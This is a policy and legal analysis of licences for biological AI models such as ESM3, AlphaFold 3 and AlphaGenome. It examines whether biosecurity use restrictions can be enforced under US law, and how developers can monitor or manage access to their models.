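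The terms are more lenient for paying customers on SageMaker, who lose the model after a breach but "may retain access to and use of the Outputs". That makes sense for a drug company that has paid for its results, but it is backwards for biosecurity, because by the time anyone discovers misuse, the dangerous item may be the design rather than the model. The terms for AlphaGenome's hosted version are the strictest on outputs. A user whom Google expels for a breach must delete all outputs and require everyone who received them, except scientific journals, to do the same.

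Google DeepMind reserves the widest set of remedies in the AlphaGenome weight terms. Google may revoke permission if it reasonably believes someone has broken the terms, and users who break them must cover Google's costs if a third party sues as a result. Google may also seek an injunction, a court order to stop, without proving actual damages. That wording is useful for biosecurity because a dangerous design might threaten many people without costing Google any money. A court may still decide for itself whether an injunction is justified.

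The table compares licences for particular biological models.

| Model | Who may use it | Biological uses forbidden | Later recipients | Who may change the terms | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 2024 licence | Non-commercial users | Drug discovery; undisclosed work with sequences of concern; anything EvolutionaryScale finds dangerous | Must get a copy of the licence; no companies | EvolutionaryScale | Loss of access to services; no general termination clause |
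| ESMC 300M, Cambrian Open | Anyone | As in the acceptable use policy for ESM3 | Must get a copy, even with outputs | EvolutionaryScale | Termination; user deletes model and outputs |
| ESMC on SageMaker | Paying customers, for drug discovery | As in the acceptable use policy for ESM3 | No sharing | EvolutionaryScale | Termination; user keeps outputs |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Approved non-commercial users | Unlawful uses and those in a separate policy | No sharing outside the organisation | Google | Google may investigate and enforce |
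| AlphaGenome weights | Non-commercial users and journalists | Dangerous, illegal or malicious activities; clinical use | Must get a copy and a notice | Google, usually with 14 days' delay | Revocation, deletion, possible injunction |
| InstaDeep models | Non-commercial users, unless separately licensed | Illegal, harmful or malicious activities | No relicensing or resale | No amendment clause | Termination on reasonable suspicion; user deletes the model |
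| Evo 2, Apache 2.0 | Anyone | None | Must get the licence and notices | Nobody, for copies already released | Covers only matters such as missing notices |

### What the commercial clauses protect

About 240 words of the ESM3 licence's use restrictions concern commerce, drug discovery and rival models, but no sentence in the licence describes a biological harm. The restrictions specify that even "structure tokens", the symbols in which ESM3 represents a protein's shape, count as outputs and may not be used commercially. In the AlphaGenome weight terms, the clause on commercial use is about 120 words long, and the clause on illegal and dangerous activities is about 60.

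The Cambrian Open licence allows drug discovery, but a company that finds a drug with the model must label it "Generated with ESM", including in public disclosures to the U.S. Food and Drug Administration. Benchling's terms for the Boltz models list six restrictions, on matters such as copying, reverse engineering and competing products. Only one of them, a general ban on unlawful use, could cover biological weapons, although Benchling's customer agreement also applies.

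Exceptions to this pattern include Profluent, which names particular biological uses, and Biohub's later policy, which names weapons. A short restriction can also give a developer more power than a long one. For example, EvolutionaryScale's ban on "objectionable" use gives it wider discretion than its longer commercial clauses do.

The two kinds of clause differ partly because developing a biological weapon is already a crime in many countries, whatever a licence adds, while using a freely available model to find a drug is normally lawful. A developer that wants to prevent that use therefore has to define exactly what it forbids. A loosely worded clause could leave it unclear whether a university spin-out, for example, may use the model.

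The commercial clauses also protect income. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 licence bans drug discovery, identifying targets, hits and leads, selecting drug candidates and optimising leads. The company's SageMaker licence for ESMC permits the same activities for paying customers, listing them as the "Permitted Purpose". When AlphaFold 3 launched, Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI for science, said the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic Labs' ability to pursue commercial drug discovery (The Decoder, 2024). Isomorphic is DeepMind's sister company and uses the model to find drugs.

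The biosecurity clauses protect people who are not parties to the licence, such as the possible victims of an outbreak. They also protect the developer, which can point to the ban if someone misuses its model. EvolutionaryScale's 2024 policy explicitly gives priority to protecting the developer. If the policy conflicts with the customer's agreement, the provision "more protective of EvolutionaryScale and the Services" prevails.

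A developer loses a sale when a company uses its free model to find drugs, so it has a financial reason to pursue that company. It usually has no comparable reason to look for dangerous research. The developer can also sell exemptions from a commercial ban, as InstaDeep does by offering separate licences, which makes the ban more valuable to keep. A ban on dangerous use brings in no money directly, so a developer keeps it mainly because of its values, its reputation and its fear of blame.

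### How a vaccine laboratory would read the terms

The 2024 ESM3 licence bans every stage of developing a "pharmaceutical of any kind", with no exception for non-profit work. This almost certainly covers vaccines, so a university laboratory could not use the model to redesign a surface protein from a dangerous virus so that it holds its shape in a vaccine. The ban applies whether or not the work poses a biosecurity risk.

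The Cambrian Open licence for ESMC 300M allows drug discovery, so the laboratory next has to check the acceptable use policy. It first has to decide whether the surface protein is a sequence of concern. The protein helps the virus enter cells, which suggests that it is one, but it cannot infect anyone on its own. The policy doesn't settle this question or specify whether predicting the protein's structure is a "use" that the laboratory must report. EvolutionaryScale may restrict the work if the laboratory reports it, but the laboratory may be in breach if it doesn't.

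Another clause in the policy forbids use in "high-risk activities", including those where failure could lead to death or injury. Almost any faulty drug, including a vaccine, can injure people, so the clause, read literally, would prohibit much of the drug discovery for which EvolutionaryScale sells access on SageMaker. The policy applies there too, because it overrides the SageMaker licence wherever the policy is stricter. EvolutionaryScale presumably didn't intend this prohibition, but the laboratory can rely only on the wording.

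Google's ban on "dangerous" activities raises a similar difficulty. Google also bans "illegal" activities, which suggests that "dangerous" covers some lawful work. Growing a live virus in a high-containment laboratory, for example, is dangerous in the ordinary sense but lawful with the right permits. Google would probably not object if the work were for vaccine research, but the laboratory can't confirm that from the text.

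Even the more detailed commercial terms leave researchers unsure what is allowed. In *Do the terms of the open-source version allow use with automated systems?*, a question on AlphaFold 3's public code page, SuhasSrinivasan (2024) asked whether users could feed the model's predictions into docking software, which estimates how molecules bind. The terms for the hosted version forbade this, but the terms for the downloadable version did not mention it. Another researcher had the same question, and a member of the AlphaFold 3 team replied that they would have to consult their lawyers. Monash University's guide for its researchers, *AlphaFold 3*, recommends legal advice for any project that has or may have commercial interests.

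Vague biosecurity wording is likely to affect careful users most, since they may choose another model or wait for permission. A more precise clause could refer to official lists of controlled pathogens and toxins, forbid work intended to make the listed agents more harmful, and exempt research that an institution's biosafety committee has approved. A laboratory could then check its own compliance.

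Biohub's policy bans breaches of biosafety and biosecurity standards, which are set outside the policy, but it doesn't specify which standards apply. It also forbids the "handling of weapons and regulated substances", which could apply even to a laboratory that has every permit it needs. Bans based on lists of specific agents could miss a generated protein that is harmful but resembles nothing listed, so a developer would also need a general ban on designing harmful agents.

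## Whether a use restriction can be enforced

A developer that catches somebody using its model for a forbidden purpose can bring two main kinds of claim: a copyright claim, that the user copied its property without permission, and a contract claim, that the user broke a promise. The copyright claim is more powerful because it works even against people who never agreed to the licence, but the developer must own a copyright to bring it.

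Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, examined how such claims would probably fare in US courts. Henderson is a computer scientist at Princeton and Lemley a law professor at Stanford. They wrote mainly about chatbots and image generators, but most of their argument also applies to biological models:

1. A developer can enforce a licence through copyright only if it owns the copyright in what it licenses.
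2. It probably owns no copyright in model weights or in what a model produces.
3. It must therefore rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to the terms.
4. Copyright law may block a contract claim that tries to recreate a right copyright law withholds.
5. Other laws, such as those against hacking, offer little help.

They conclude that developers and policymakers should not rely heavily on these terms, and that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid.

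### Copyright in weights

US copyright law requires a human author. In its March 2023 guidance on AI-generated material, the US Copyright Office looked for a person who had exercised "creative control" over the work, and compared someone who prompts an image generator to a client instructing an artist. Henderson and Lemley think training a model is similar, because the developer chooses the data and the method but an automated process sets the model's billions of numbers.

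Copyright also excludes systems and methods of operation, however valuable. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, traces this rule to an 1879 Supreme Court case about a book that explained a bookkeeping system. The author's copyright covered the book but not the system. McCabe, a former corporate intellectual property lawyer, argues that copyright excludes model weights too, because they make a machine work and express nothing to a reader.

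A developer could reply that courts protect compiled software, the ones and zeros a computer runs, even though people can't read that either. Downloading weights also copies the whole file, whereas many cases on functional software involved copying only a part. Henderson and Lemley answer that compiled software is a translation of code a programmer wrote, but nobody wrote the weights.

The developer might instead claim copyright in its selection of training data. Biological developers may have a slightly better case here than chatbot developers, who often start with whatever they can collect from the internet. Arc, for example, deliberately left some genomes out of Evo 2's dataset. But natural DNA sequences are facts, which copyright doesn't protect, and a copyright in the selection would cover the dataset rather than the model itself. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model usually resembles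 its dataset closely enough to infringe such a copyright.

Copyright probably protects the software that runs a model, but users can often replace that software with their own. AlphaGenome's users don't need to, because Google DeepMind publishes the code under Apache 2.0 and restricts only the weights, where its copyright is weakest.

These are predictions about what courts would decide. Meta came close to testing them in 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama language model. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

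### Conditions and covenants

Even if a court found copyright in a model's weights, the developer would still have to show that the user broke a condition of the licence and not merely a covenant. A condition limits the permission itself, so a user who breaks it is copying without permission and may infringe copyright. A covenant is a promise attached to the permission, and breaking it is only a breach of contract.

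Two cases show the difference between a condition and a covenant. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a company used open-source software for model railways without including the credits and notices that the licence required. A federal appeals court held that these requirements were conditions, so the software's author could sue for copyright infringement. *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010) concerned a program that played the online game World of Warcraft for its users. The game's terms banned such programs, but another appeals court treated the ban as a covenant. It held that a breach could be infringement only if it involved one of the rights that copyright gives an owner, such as copying, distributing or adapting the work.

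A duty to include the licence when sharing model weights looks like the terms in *Jacobsen*, because it governs distribution. A ban on designing toxins looks more like the ban on automated play, because it governs what people do with a lawfully obtained copy. A court would therefore probably treat it as a covenant, even if the developer called it a condition.

A developer could avoid part of this problem by wording the licence carefully. Fine-tuning creates a modified version of a model, and adapting a work is one of the copyright owner's rights. A rule against fine-tuning on viruses that infect humans is therefore more likely to count as a condition than a general ban on dangerous use is. The developer could also end the licence after a breach, so that any further copying of the weights would be unauthorised. Both approaches still require a copyright in the weights.

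### Who has agreed to the terms

US courts readily accept online terms as contracts, even though few people read them. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) reports that all 86 generative AI tools it studied came with terms. It cites an earlier study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to the terms.

Whether a website's terms are enforceable depends partly on how the site presents them. Henderson and Lemley describe a 2025 appeals court decision that treated terms as enforceable when users must click to accept them, but not when they are merely posted somewhere on the site. A notice beside the sign-in button warning that anyone who continues accepts the terms falls in between.

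Google DeepMind is in a fairly strong position to enforce its terms for AlphaFold 3, since each user has to request the weights. The ESM3 licence treats any use of the model as acceptance, but that may not help much against someone who got the file from a colleague and never saw the licence.

Contracts generally bind only the people who made them. Suppose one laboratory accepts a licence, fine-tunes the model and posts the new weights without the terms, and a second laboratory downloads them and uses them to design a toxin. The developer could sue the first laboratory for leaving out the terms, but the second never agreed to them. If copyright covered the weights, the developer could have a claim against both laboratories.

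Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing. Courts have sometimes applied restrictions on software to its later owners, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would work for model weights or outputs, because there is probably no property to which the restriction could attach.

### When copyright law blocks a contract claim

A user who clicked "accept" may still have a defence. Federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Contract claims arise under state law, so a court may refuse to enforce a company's standard terms where they restrict copying that Congress left unrestricted.

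This defence can apply even to material that has no copyright, if it belongs to a broad type of work that copyright law covers. A court could therefore find that a developer has no copyright in its weights, and also reject its contract claim because it sees the contract as an attempt to create one. In a 2004 case about ideas, one federal appeals court held that copyright law does not override claims over things that are wholly ineligible for copyright. A developer could cite that decision, but Henderson and Lemley think it conflicts with the statute and hope other courts ignore it.

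Courts disagree about how far the defence extends to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago reasoned that contracts differ in kind from copyright because a contract affects only its parties, while copyright applies to everyone. Many courts have followed it. In 2022, the appeals court in New York took a stricter view and rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had copied its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius did not own the songs, and the court found that its claim amounted to a claim over copying.

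A federal judge in California went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), where X had sued a company that collected and sold public posts from its platform. The judge held that X could not use its terms to build a "private copyright system", but accepted that state laws with other aims, such as privacy, could survive.

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building rival models to be the hardest to enforce under these decisions. They expect non-commercial restrictions to do better, and some safety rules to do best, because those rules protect the public and have less to do with copying. The drafters of the biological model licences had almost the reverse priorities and focused mostly on commercial use. The ESM3 licence's ban on training rival models would be especially open to challenge.

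A clause against dangerous use would also have to be precise. Henderson and Lemley think that "highly specific terms furthest from copying may survive challenge" and that vague ones will face more scrutiny. A ban on making a listed pathogen more transmissible would therefore be more likely to survive than a ban on anything "objectionable". However, such a ban has little to do with copying, which helps protect it as a contract term but makes it hard to enforce through copyright. A developer drafting a safety clause may have to choose between protecting its contract claim and protecting its copyright claim.

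### What a court could order

Winning a contract claim may not achieve much, because damages normally compensate claimants for their own losses. A developer can at least argue that it lost a licence fee if a company finds a drug using a model licensed only for non-commercial use. But if a laboratory secretly uses the model to design a toxin, the developer has usually lost nothing that a court can measure, however great the danger to other people.

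The developer could write a fixed penalty into the licence, but US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum far above any plausible loss. It could also ask for an injunction, a possibility covered by Google's terms for the AlphaGenome weights. An injunction might stop a known laboratory partway through a project, but it would do little once the laboratory had sent the design to others.

Other laws give developers little help in enforcing a use restriction. The Supreme Court decided in 2021 that people don't break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they were entitled to access, and anyone who downloads open weights has access to the whole model. The Copyright Office has said that bypassing a model's safety guardrails does not violate the federal ban on breaking digital locks. Trade secret law can't help once a developer has published the weights, because they are no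 longer secret. It might help with AlphaFold 3, whose weights Google gives only to approved users.

A developer that hosts a model doesn't need any of these claims to act, because it can close the user's account.

### The missing lawsuits and the case for licences

Henderson and Lemley found that no model creator had sued for money or an injunction over such terms, although some had suspended accounts. People had openly breached the terms by using image generators to make sexual images of others without their consent, which many of the licences forbid. San Francisco's city attorney, rather than a developer enforcing its licence, sued the owners of websites offering such images.

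Cost doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, since some of these developers are among the world's largest companies. Henderson and Lemley suspect that the companies doubt they would win. A company that trained its models on other people's websites, sometimes against those websites' terms, also has reason not to help strengthen such terms. Biological developers that train mainly on public sequence databases have less reason to worry about this, but they could still lose and set a precedent for everyone else.

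The finding dates from 2025. It is consistent with McCabe's 2026 remark that billions of dollars were flowing through AI contract provisions "that courts have not yet examined", but he was discussing business contracts over what AI systems learn. His remark doesn't rule out a more recent suit over dangerous use, or a dispute that ended in a private settlement. The shortage of cases shows only that the clauses are untested in court. Henderson and Lemley report no case in which a court struck down a biosecurity clause on the grounds they describe.

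Defenders of behavioural licences don't usually claim that a licence alone can stop misuse. In 2024, the image-model developer Stability AI told the US government that its "first line of defense" could include filtering data and training models to behave more safely, with use restrictions on its most capable models as a further measure. Meta likewise cited its list of prohibited uses and guides for responsible development.

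Some supporters have tried to make the clauses clearer. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff and colleagues, 2024) argued for standard wording that developers could adapt to particular fields, such as medicine, using software tools. McDuff and colleagues worried that having many different licences would confuse users and weaken the licences' effect. Standard wording would help reduce vagueness, but it could not create a copyright in weights.

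The best argument for these clauses is that people often obey terms nobody could enforce. Henderson and Lemley acknowledge that a company may comply to avoid an expensive lawsuit, even one it would probably win, and they cite research finding that people feel they should keep to contracts the law wouldn't enforce. They have also seen AI companies threaten to enforce their terms. Newman and Sawicki cite evidence that terms the law has made void can still intimidate users. They consider this a harm and want penalties for companies that overuse such terms.

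That influence falls mostly on people who care about rules. Henderson and Lemley warn that the terms may discourage honest safety research without stopping anyone malicious, and may lead others to think the law has dealt with the danger. A vaccine laboratory might obey an unclear clause by abandoning useful work, so obedience alone doesn't show that a clause does good.

### Who may sue

Normally only the parties to a contract can enforce it. With a biosecurity clause, this leaves the developer to decide whether to enforce it, though the developer may have lost no money, and excludes the people whom a misused model could harm. The main exception is for third-party beneficiaries, outsiders whom a contract is meant to benefit. Sonar's *Will the new judicial ruling in the Vizio lawsuit strengthen the GPL* gives the example of somebody who hires a baker to deliver a cake to their mother, who can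 sue the baker if the cake doesn't arrive.

*Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*, a case in a California state court, may show whether this exception covers a standard software licence. Vizio's televisions run partly on open-source software, some of it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires companies that distribute the software to make its source code available. The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a non-profit, bought Vizio televisions and asked for the code. It considered Vizio's response inadequate and sued in October 2021. The law firm Baker Botts points out that SFC sued as a consumer, not as the software's creator.

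In December 2023, the court ruled that copyright law did not override SFC's contract claim and let the case continue, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). The court did not decide whether SFC was a third-party beneficiary. Spider's Web's *Ten spór może zmienić przyszłość TV* (2026), a Polish news report, describes the 2023 decisions as already giving buyers a right to the code. DLA Piper's narrower account is more convincing, because the parties were still preparing for trial on the issue more than two years later.

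SFC also argues that it has a direct contract with Vizio because it accepted Vizio's offer to supply the code, according to *Is the contract restricted to the buyers* (daroc, 2026), a comment by an editor of the Linux news site LWN. If SFC wins only on that argument, the case will do little to clarify the rights of outsiders.

FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy Vs Vizio Trial* (2026) reported that in early December 2025 Judge Sandy Leal tentatively ruled that Vizio had a duty to give SFC the code for a television SFC had bought. Later that month, she ruled that Vizio did not have to supply code that users could reinstall on the television. The trial was due in January 2026, but the court took it off the calendar because another trial overran. Leal issued another ruling in February, and by May the trial had been rescheduled for 10 August. Spider's Web expected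 a decision within three to six months of the trial, so if the trial went ahead on time, the decision may not come until early 2027.

Even a clear victory for SFC might not help the public enforce a biosecurity clause. Under the GPL, people who receive the software are due something definite, its source code, whereas a ban on weapons work protects everyone. A court may therefore doubt that the developer and the user meant to let everyone sue.

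A developer could avoid that doubt by naming a beneficiary in the licence, as Benchling's terms do for Boltz. A named biosecurity organisation could sue a user even if the developer did not want to, though it would still have to prove the breach and find a useful remedy. Naming the organisation would not bind the developer unless the developer also made it a separate promise.

### Patents as a firmer basis

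Patent law gives a licensor a stronger initial position because a patent covers the use of an invention as well as its manufacture and sale. Anyone who uses the invention without permission may infringe, even if they never signed a contract. A US patent owner that proves infringement can also recover at least a reasonable royalty without showing that it lost sales.

The Broad Institute, a biomedical research centre in Massachusetts, has used this power to set ethical limits on the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In 2016, it licensed its CRISPR patents to the agricultural company Monsanto but barred it from making gene drives, which spread an altered gene through a wild population, or sterile seeds that would force farmers to buy new ones each year. Monsanto also could not use the technology on tobacco for smoking. *The rise of the ethical license* (Guerrini et al., 2017) discusses the Monsanto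 licence as an example of patent holders governing a technology through their licences.

Monsanto differed from a typical user of a downloadable model. Broad knew who it was and negotiated the terms with it. Monsanto also needed permission to sell products that it could hardly sell in secret, and it had a lot to lose. Universities have generally been able to use Broad's CRISPR tools for research without negotiating such a licence, so the ethical terms mainly restrain companies.

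Developers of biological models can't easily copy this approach. They might patent a new method or a molecule that a model designed, but McCabe considers patent law poorly suited to the learning that builds up inside an AI system. OpenCRISPR-1 is a better candidate for a patent than a file of weights because it is a specific gene editor. Patents also expire, usually 20 years after the application, and apply only in the countries that grant them. An applicant has to publish how the invention works, so a patent would be a poor way to control a dangerous method.

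A patent doesn't commit the developer to keeping its restrictions either. Broad could grant the next company a licence without them, unless it had promised somebody else that it wouldn't.

### Three users

Suppose a developer offers a protein model for download. Users must click to accept a licence that forbids designing toxins and requires them to report work on sequences of concern. Assume that copyright doesn't protect the weights, so the developer has only a contract claim.

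A use restriction has almost no chance of deterring someone who is planning an attack. That person can click "accept" under a false name, which probably creates a contract, but the developer doesn't know whom to sue and has no financial loss to recover. They can also find a copy that somebody else has uploaded without the licence, in which case there may be no contract at all. If investigators did identify the attacker, the criminal penalties would be far worse than anything a licence could add.

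A researcher in a university laboratory might click "accept" without reading the licence, then start redesigning a viral protein without reporting it as the licence required. She has probably made a contract, although it may not bind the university if she had no authority to sign on its behalf. The reporting rule is about safety, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving the copyright defence, but damages would be close to zero.

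A letter from the developer to the university might still stop the work within days, because the university has grants and a reputation to protect. But the threat of a letter can't deter a researcher who doesn't know about the restriction. The restriction would work better if the university's legal office or biosafety committee checked the licence before anyone downloaded the model. If a collaborator had sent the researcher the weights without the licence, the developer would probably have no contract claim against her, but the same letter might persuade the university to stop the work.

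A use restriction is most likely to deter a company with assets and a reputation. Its lawyers are likely to read the licence before its scientists use the model, and future investors may ask whether it complied. It can pay damages, and an injunction would be expensive for it. It can also afford to argue that copyright law overrides the contract, but may decide that complying is cheaper.

Such a company probably didn't want to make a weapon. The clause is more likely to affect legitimate work that is close to what it prohibits, such as turning a bacterial toxin into a cancer drug. The company might report the project and ask for permission, or it might choose a model under a permissive licence, in which case the developer would know nothing about the work.

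## Whether anyone can see a breach

A developer can act on a licence breach only if it learns of it. How much it can see of its users' activity depends on how it supplies the model. Outsiders such as funders, journalists and fellow scientists have to check the developer's own promises, and they usually see much less. A company that logs every query its customers send could still drop one of its own limits without anyone outside noticing.

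### What a developer sees of its users

Developers learn very little from a click-through form. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models and datasets, lets developers require users to register and accept a licence before downloading, as NTI notes. The developer then has a record that somebody with a certain email address accepted the terms, which may help in a contract dispute but doesn't show what the person did afterwards.

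Google DeepMind collects more information from people who want the weights of AlphaFold 3. Applicants give their name, country, institutional email address and Google account. They also name a non-commercial organisation with a web page, which can be on LinkedIn, to confirm that it exists. Google aims to reply within two to three working days. These details help establish who the applicants are and where they work, but not what they plan to design.

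Each copy of the weights also contains an identifier specific to the request, and Google keeps its record of the request even if the user deletes their Google account. If a copy appeared on a public website with the identifier intact, Google could probably trace the person who requested it. Google could not use the identifier to detect a forbidden project that stayed on one laboratory's machines. Monash University supports the scheme by providing the software and reference data on its computing cluster but requiring researchers to obtain their own weights.

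When a developer hosts its model, it can see users' work and filter it, as Biohub does. However, Biohub reserves the right to monitor use without committing to do so. It asks people who notice a violation to write to its privacy email address.

Filters also miss some dangerous designs. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue that software cannot yet reliably tell whether a protein is dangerous, because users can get around keyword filters, comparison with known pathogens misses designs that resemble nothing known, and predictions of toxicity are unreliable. One response is to check the request instead of the design. In *AI Can Design New Proteins. It’s Time to Build Real Biosecurity Guardrails*, Yassif, Teran and Palmer describe an NTI prototype for tools that design proteins to bind to a chosen target. It flags worrying targets before the tool produces anything.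 They present it as a proof of principle, and its database of harmful targets still needs work.

Feldman and colleagues would rather check the user, as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. A research institution would vouch for each of its scientists, and the host would screen their outputs and watch for unusual patterns over time. Suppose a scientist has declared a project on influenza vaccines and generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The software flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit the project, and the work continues. If the scientist had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes, the same sequences would lead to a closer review. Only a person could suspend a user, and hosts would share lists of those they had excluded.

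Feldman and colleagues expect the shared lists to stop excluded users from moving to another platform. The lists work only for models that people can't download, so they would not keep anyone from using ESMC. Other companies can also host ESMC. Phylo (2026) offers it and its companion model on its service, Biomni Lab, so Phylo is better placed than Biohub to see what Biomni Lab's users ask for. When a user downloads a model, the developer usually learns of a breach only if they publish the work, a colleague reports it or a DNA manufacturer notices a suspicious order.

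### How licence terms get lost

Even the terms often disappear as people copy and modify a model. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) collected the details of 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets, and selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes". They searched GitHub, a website where programmers share software, for Python code that loaded these models, and compared each model's licence with that of the software that used it.

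By the study's rules, 35.5% of 362,424 links between a model and a software project violated the model's licence. In 85% of the violations, a project under a permissive licence used a model under a licence written for machine learning, the category that includes most use-restriction licences. Only 0.4% of the projects that used such models had a machine-learning licence themselves.

These figures depend heavily on how one reads the duty to pass on a model's terms. A program that fetches the model from its original page may not contain the weights, so the program's permissive licence may cover only its own code. When Jewitt and colleagues applied a compatibility table from the European Commission, the violation rate fell to 3.2%, or to 1.1% with an earlier research team's table. They argue that the older tables leave out the special terms of machine-learning licences. Their study measured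 mismatched licences, so it doesn't show how often people put models to forbidden uses.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined a situation closer to that of a laboratory that fine-tunes a protein model and republishes it. It compared 320,065 models on Hugging Face with the models they were built from and found that about 48,000 (15%) had a different licence. Most changes were from restrictive licences to looser ones. Google's licence for its Gemma language models, for example, lists forbidden uses and requires anyone who shares a modified version to include the agreement. When the licence changed, the new one was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, which do not forbid any use.

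Carelessness probably explains much of this, because people also omit the licence texts and notices that permissive licences require. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, examined 4,077 models labelled with one of three common permissive licences and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. When a model did include the text and copyright notice, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Developers of biological models likewise rely on people copying the licence files with the weights to pass on their bans on dangerous use. None of these studies reports biological models separately, so the rate among biologists could be higher or lower.

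A site that hosts copies of a model can do some of the monitoring. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), Hugging Face removed two models related to the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, and its staff publicly cited a section of the underlying project's licence. A hosting site could also compare each new model's licence with its parent's and question any missing restriction, but it would not see what people do with a model after downloading it. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) found Responsible AI Licences on 12.1% of Hugging Face models and argued that developers need new tools to check whether users comply with them.

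### NTI's framework for managed access

Under managed access, checks come before release, when the developer can still refuse. NTI's framework begins by rating, from 1 to 4, how much a tool could help somebody cause harm. NTI lists misuse scenarios for eight types of tool. Three features can raise the rating: training on new experimental data, the ability to produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms.

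The developer then chooses between releasing the full model and offering it through an API. NTI allows lighter checks for API users because the host can watch their requests.

| Risk level | NTI's example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General protein or genome model without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
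| 3, medium | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

The developer adds checks as access becomes more sensitive. To identify a legitimate user, it verifies an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. To establish that the user has a reason for access, it might also hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and look for publications or other links to science. To verify a specific project, it examines grant papers or evidence of institutional oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans. For high-risk orders, DNA manufacturers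 often also require signed approval from a biosafety officer.

NTI recommends that the licence for a level 2 model let users share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users, and that licences at levels 3 and 4 forbid sharing. For the riskier models, it suggests having users sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it, or providing a protected system on which they can run the model but not copy its weights. It says API hosts can start by counting queries and looking for unusual patterns, but it considers many monitoring methods underdeveloped.

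Current practice does not match this scale well. AlphaFold 3 resembles the level 1 example, which anyone could download under NTI's scheme, yet Google screens every applicant, apparently more for commercial reasons than for biosecurity. ESMC is closer to the level 2 example, but Biohub offers its weights openly. A specialist might rate either model differently. NTI would prefer biosecurity experts to help with the rating, but many developers can't get that help, so it offers guidance for rating their own tools. Developers who rate their own tools and want fewer restrictions have an incentive to choose a lower level, and the framework is voluntary.

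### An outside gatekeeper

A developer can let another organisation decide who gets access. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes such an arrangement for the data and code from a study published in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as ricin, so that DNA manufacturers' screening software missed them. They waited to publish until manufacturers had widely adopted improvements to the software. Some of the data and code could still help someone evade screening, so the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls who receives it.

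Applicants tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and why they want the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. IBBIS has sorted the material into tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most hazardous software. Approved users sign an agreement that is suited to the material they will receive and forbids them to disclose it. IBBIS can lift restrictions when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer run the scheme.

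Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently, so the checks don't depend on Microsoft renewing a budget each year. The people who decide on requests also have no product to sell. It is less clear whether the scheme binds Microsoft itself, which presumably still holds the originals. IBBIS's control over access restrains Microsoft only if Microsoft has promised not to hand out copies another way.

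The scheme also can't track the material once an approved user has it. From then on, IBBIS relies on the signed agreement, much as a developer relies on a licence, though IBBIS knows who signed and what they said they would do. A committee can probably run such a scheme for a specialised set of files, but it would struggle with a popular protein model that thousands of laboratories want to use.

### Cost, delay and unequal access

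Checking takes money and staff. Smaller organisations that NTI interviewed mentioned hosting bills and legal fees, and one expected to spend staff time on every applicant. University teams often lack both, and high staff turnover makes it hard to keep a system running. Interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they had the staff and computers.

NTI proposes that funders provide cheap computing and pay for shared platforms and standard licences. Its interviewees warned that such platforms would be expensive, that some foreign scientists might find it difficult to use one run by the US government, and that others might hesitate to identify themselves for fear of funding cuts or intimidation. Feldman and colleagues would leave the vetting to universities, which already check the people they hire. That would save the host money mostly by moving the cost to the universities.

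Delay worries researchers too. Feldman and colleagues reply that scientists already need approval for laboratory work and grants, so a single extra request adds little. This is convincing for a project planned months ahead, but less so in an outbreak. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, is building an AI platform to help produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. A 30-day review, the longest Biohub expects for its own requests, would use almost a third of that time. Carter and Olsen, in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, want CEPI to set clear criteria for access in advance. CEPI could also approve likely users before an emergency.

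Unequal access is harder to fix. A scientist at a famous university can provide an institutional address, publications and a colleague to vouch for her, but a new laboratory in a poor country may have none of these, even if it is closest to an outbreak. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for unaffiliated people to use the most dangerous tools alone, but they would let institutions sponsor outsiders. NTI recommends accepting several kinds of evidence, and one of its interviewees wanted a person rather than an automated check to make the judgement. NTI also argues that an API can widen access, because users don't need powerful computers or the skill to install a model.

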